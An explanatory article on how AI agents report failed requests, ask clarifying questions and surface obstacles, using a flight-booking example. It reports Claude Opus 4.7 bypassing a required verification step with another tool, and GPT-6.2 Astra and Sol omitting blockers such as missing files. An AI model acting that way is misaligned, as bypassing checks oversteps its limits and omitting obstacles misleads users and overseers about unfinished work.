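When an agent can't fulfil a request, it should say what it can't do and why, what it has already done, and what the nearest supported alternative is. In the flight example, an agent that searched first could write: "The next flight has no window seats, so I haven't cancelled your booking. I could book an aisle seat on that flight or a window seat on the one after. Would you like either of those?"

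An agent that had already cancelled the flight should say so first: "I've cancelled your original flight, and you don't have a replacement." The traveller needs to know this more urgently than why the search failed. If a tool returns an unclear result and the agent doesn't know whether the action worked, it should say that too. Otherwise the user may repeat a payment that went through or rely on one that didn't.

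The agent should offer the alternative and wait for an answer. An aisle seat might suit one traveller and be useless to another, so booking it without asking could be a wrong action. The agent doesn't need to ask if it can get exactly the same result another way, such as by sending a copy of an email when the forwarding tool is broken, provided no rule forbids it. But in one *AgentAbstain* task, Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool to get around a required verification step, which changed what the user had asked for.

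Asking a question is better than declining when some answer would make a supported action fit the request. The agent should name the missing detail and say what it will do once it has it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of "give Sarah a bonus", where a payroll tool needs to know which Sarah, how much and why. If no answer would help, as with the seat for a cello, a question only delays telling the user that the agent can't do what they asked.

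Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself. If it isn't sure whether a payment went through, for example, it should first make one limited check that changes nothing. If it still isn't sure, it should pass the task to a person and explain what it tried, which condition it couldn't meet and what the person has to decide.

Too many questions also make an agent tiresome to use. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't answer, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. In the flight example, the agent would search for alternatives while it waits but wouldn't cancel anything.

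### Unreported obstacles

Newer models aren't always better at reporting obstacles. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two models that scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

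An omission like this can make an unfinished task look finished. A user who doesn't know that a file was missing can't supply it, and may rely on a result produced without it.

A developer can also avoid relying on the model's account by having the agent's software add a list of failed tool calls and completed changes to the final message. The software already records each call and its result. The list would reveal a missing file that produced an error, as well as a cancellation that the agent left out. It wouldn't reveal conflicting evidence, because every call in the log would appear to have succeeded.
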